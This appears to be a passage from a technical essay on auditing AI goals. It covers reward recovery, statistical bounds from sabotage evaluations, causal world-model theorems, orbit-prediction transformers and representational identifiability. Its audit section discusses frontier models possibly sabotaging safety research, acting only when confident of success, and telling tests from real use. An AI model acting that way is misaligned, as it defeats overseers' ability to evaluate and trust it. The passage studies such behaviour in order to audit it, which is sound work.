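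Patel and colleagues report that the rewards they recovered matched the true training reward better than those from standard methods. Training on the recovered rewards also reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the true reward. These results support using these rewards to train another model for the same purpose, but they are weaker evidence about what the first model is trying to do, because a model's goal can differ from the reward that trained it. In CoinRun, agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, but an auditor who recovered that reward perfectly would still have been wrong about where the agents would run when the coin moved.

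### What an audit can state

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They reported "no confirmed instances" of sabotage in the runs they examined, but this does not establish what the models' goals are. UK AISI cautions that these methods might miss a sophisticated model that would attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

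If $n$ independent runs contain no misbehavior, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate in runs of that kind is below about $3/n$. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each. The bound is about 1 percent if all 300 runs are independent. If the model always does the same thing when a scenario repeats, only 100 runs are independent, and the bound is about 3 percent.

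A bound for real use also has to allow for the difference between tests and use:

$$p_{\text{use}} \le \frac{3}{n} + \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If the model's observations indicate the right setting only 55 percent of the time, the bound rises from 3 to 13 percent. Running more tests of the same kind shrinks the first term but not the second. To reduce the second, the auditor has to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use.

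An auditor could therefore report that Opus 5.5 tries to deliver malicious code in fewer than 3 percent of simulated exercises like these, provided the classifier that reads the transcripts misses no attempts. To extend the claim to real exercises, the auditor would also have to assume something about how well the model can tell them from simulated ones.

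## Whether broad predictive success forces recovery

Most of the failures so far arose because the data came from a narrow range of conditions, so several answers fitted them. But a system that succeeds in enough different conditions may have to learn how its world works, because no shortcut would succeed in all of them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two versions of this claim.

### Reading causes from decisions

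The first concerns causal models, which specify what affects what and how strongly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision whose payoff depends on the agent's surroundings. Someone changes the surroundings and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide well without further training. They prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, an observer who knows its payoffs can work out the causal model from its decisions. The model covers everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never sees.

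For example, suppose a hospital's agent decides whether to isolate a patient it can't examine. Isolating an infected patient is worth 1, isolating a healthy one is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The observer wants to know the chance $p$ that a patient is infected if the hospital vaccinates everyone. The observer tells the agent that with probability $q$ the hospital has vaccinated everyone, and that otherwise someone has deliberately infected the patient. Isolating is then worth

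$$q(2p - 1) + (1 - q),$$

which is zero when $q = 1/(2 - 2p)$. The observer raises $q$ until the agent stops isolating. If that happens at 0.625, then $p$ is 0.2.

The observer then repeats the procedure with a hospital that withholds the vaccine from everyone. If the agent now switches at 0.833, the chance of infection is 0.4, so the vaccine halves the risk, from 0.4 to 0.2. If vaccinated people were healthier only because they were more careful, forcing or withholding the vaccine would not change the chance of infection, and the agent would switch at the same point both times. The full proof applies this method to one variable after another, starting with those that affect the payoff directly and working backward.

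The result also holds approximately for agents that make small mistakes. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 by choosing wrongly, the observer's estimates could range from 11 to 27 percent with the vaccine and from 33 to 45 percent without it, so the vaccine's effect is still visible. If the agent may lose up to 0.3, the two ranges overlap and the observer can miss the effect. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and that the observer may miss weak causal links.

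The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and with every random mixture of those changes. In the example, these include a change that makes the hospital infect its own patients. The theorem also leaves out tasks in which the agent's decision affects its surroundings, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks. They also expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model.

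The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Suppose the training data fit both a vaccine that works and one that only seems to work because careful people take it. The agent can't learn which is true, and it will make bad decisions after some changes. The agent then has the same problem as the analyst with the market records.

### Agents with many goals

The second version keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) infer the environment's transition law from behavior and known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior in a known environment.

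Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with an unknown probability. An observer asks it to make 100 attempts and to commit beforehand to either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent robot commits to the more likely outcome. If it changes its choice when $k$ is around 70, the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

Let $P$ be the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ the observer's estimate. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible. Then

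$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,000. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need these probabilities, because it can pick the action that is more likely to work without estimating how likely it is.

Real agents do well at some goals and very badly at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem by deriving a separate guarantee for each transition.

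Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also contains less information than the one in the first theorem. If two parts of the environment always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which one causes the other.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

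They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun,

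$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave it the true forces at 1 percent of the positions, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

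One objection is that the orbits barely depend on the planets' masses. A planet ten times heavier follows almost the same path around the same sun, but the force on it is ten times greater. The network could therefore learn almost nothing about the masses from the orbits, while the simple method received them directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning. The objection also doesn't explain their other results. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet to a common maximum, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and again got a wrong formula.

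In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the positions back from its internal representation of the bins, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

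They then trained networks on a simpler problem, with one planet and a fixed sun. The networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from these networks.

| | Network sees the last 2 positions | Network sees up to 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet ($R^2$) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
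| Shape of the elliptical orbit ($R^2$) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | Higher | Lower |

A network that predicts a planet's next position from only the last two can hardly avoid computing the force, because the force determines how far the next position departs from a straight continuation of those two. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend it. This also gives better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose between these networks by forecast error would therefore choose the one that represents the force less accurately.

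Liu and colleagues obtained an accurate representation of the force in a transformer, so Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show that transformers are unable to represent it. But Liu and colleagues succeeded only by limiting what the network could see, and they chose the limit because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. The limit works as an identifying assumption. Their probes also don't show that the network uses the force it represents.

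### When equal predictions fix the representation

Orbit prediction leaves open what a network represents internally. For language models, there is a theorem that goes the other way. A language model turns a text $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, at its last layer, and has another such list, $g(y)$, for each possible next token $y$. The probability of each token is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

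Dividing by the probability of some reference token $y_0$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big[g(y) - g(y_0)\big].$$

If $M$ of the differences in brackets point in independent directions, these log-odds determine $f(x)$ completely once $g$ is known. Now suppose a second model gives every token the same probability after every text. Let the columns of the matrices $L$ and $L'$ be the differences for the two models. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, so

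$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

The two models' last layers are therefore the same up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that the condition on directions is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. When it is met, any linear probe on one model's last layer has an exact counterpart on the other's. *All or None* (2024) uses results of this kind to work out which linear patterns every model with the same predictions must share. But a shared pattern can still be misread. If truth and common belief can both be read from one model, both can be read from the other, so the match between models doesn't show which of the two a probe has found.

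Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the conclusion can fail completely when the predictions are very close but not identical. Suppose one model classifies a photograph as a cat with probability 0.999, a dog with 0.0009 and a truck with 0.0001, while another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018. If the dog and truck probabilities shrink a hundredfold in both models, the divergence falls to 0.000018. But the first model still gives a dog nine times the probability of a truck, and the second does the reverse. Their log-odds differ as much as before, and so can their representations.

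In a simulation of this effect, the divergence between two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of their representations stayed near zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Two classifiers had almost the same loss, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. Their divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well, but their predictions were not nearly equal.

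Nielsen and colleagues prove that models have similar representations if they are close by a stricter measure, which compares log-probabilities across nearly all labels, including very unlikely ones. For a model with $M$ dimensions, the guarantee is informative only if this distance is below $1/(2M)$, or 0.0005 when $M$ is 1,000. In their synthetic tests, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, so the representations of large models may be more alike than the worst case suggests. These results cover only the last layer. Whether predictions determine earlier layers, where researchers often place probes, remains an open problem.

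### How much variation training supplies

The orbit experiment doesn't contradict the theorems of Richens and his colleagues, because its network never had to handle a change or pursue a goal. Every planet in its data moved undisturbed, so calculating the path from an ellipse or from forces gives the same result. By the test for safe use, either method is good enough for forecasting such planets. If a rocket pushed a planet, a force-based forecast from its last two positions would be right again almost at once, but an ellipse fitted to its whole history would be wrong. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to handle unfamiliar cases like this better, but they did not test it.

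Large language models have far more varied training. Their training text describes a huge number of experiments and accidents, and reinforcement learning gives them many tasks. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods are enough for a model to learn how its world works, and the available evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict legal moves represented the board internally. When they edited that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues tested how such networks handle new tasks. A transformer that had learned to predict moves was 95.6 percent accurate at telling which player had more pieces, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. But in a separate test, the networks tended to treat different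 boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves. One network often reconstructed the board wrongly but got its legal moves right. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move, so training on them does little to make a network learn the rest of the board.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented. The models predicted most of the remaining values poorly. They had been trained on a great deal of text about gravity, so the result may show only that they failed to apply Newton's law where it was relevant. Current models are much more capable and might do better.

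The kind of variation in the training data seems to matter more than the amount of data. Vafa and colleagues' network learned a poor map of space despite training on 20 billion tokens of orbits, and Liu and colleagues found that adding more data of the same kind brought diminishing returns. Similarly, deception probes improved more with examples in which honesty conflicted with obedience than with a larger dataset.

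Even unlimited variation in the environment would not reveal an agent's goals. Both theorems assume that the observer already knows the agent's payoffs or goals, whereas identifying a reward from two environments requires knowing how those environments work. A CoinRun agent that understands every level perfectly could be trying to reach either the coin or the right-hand wall.
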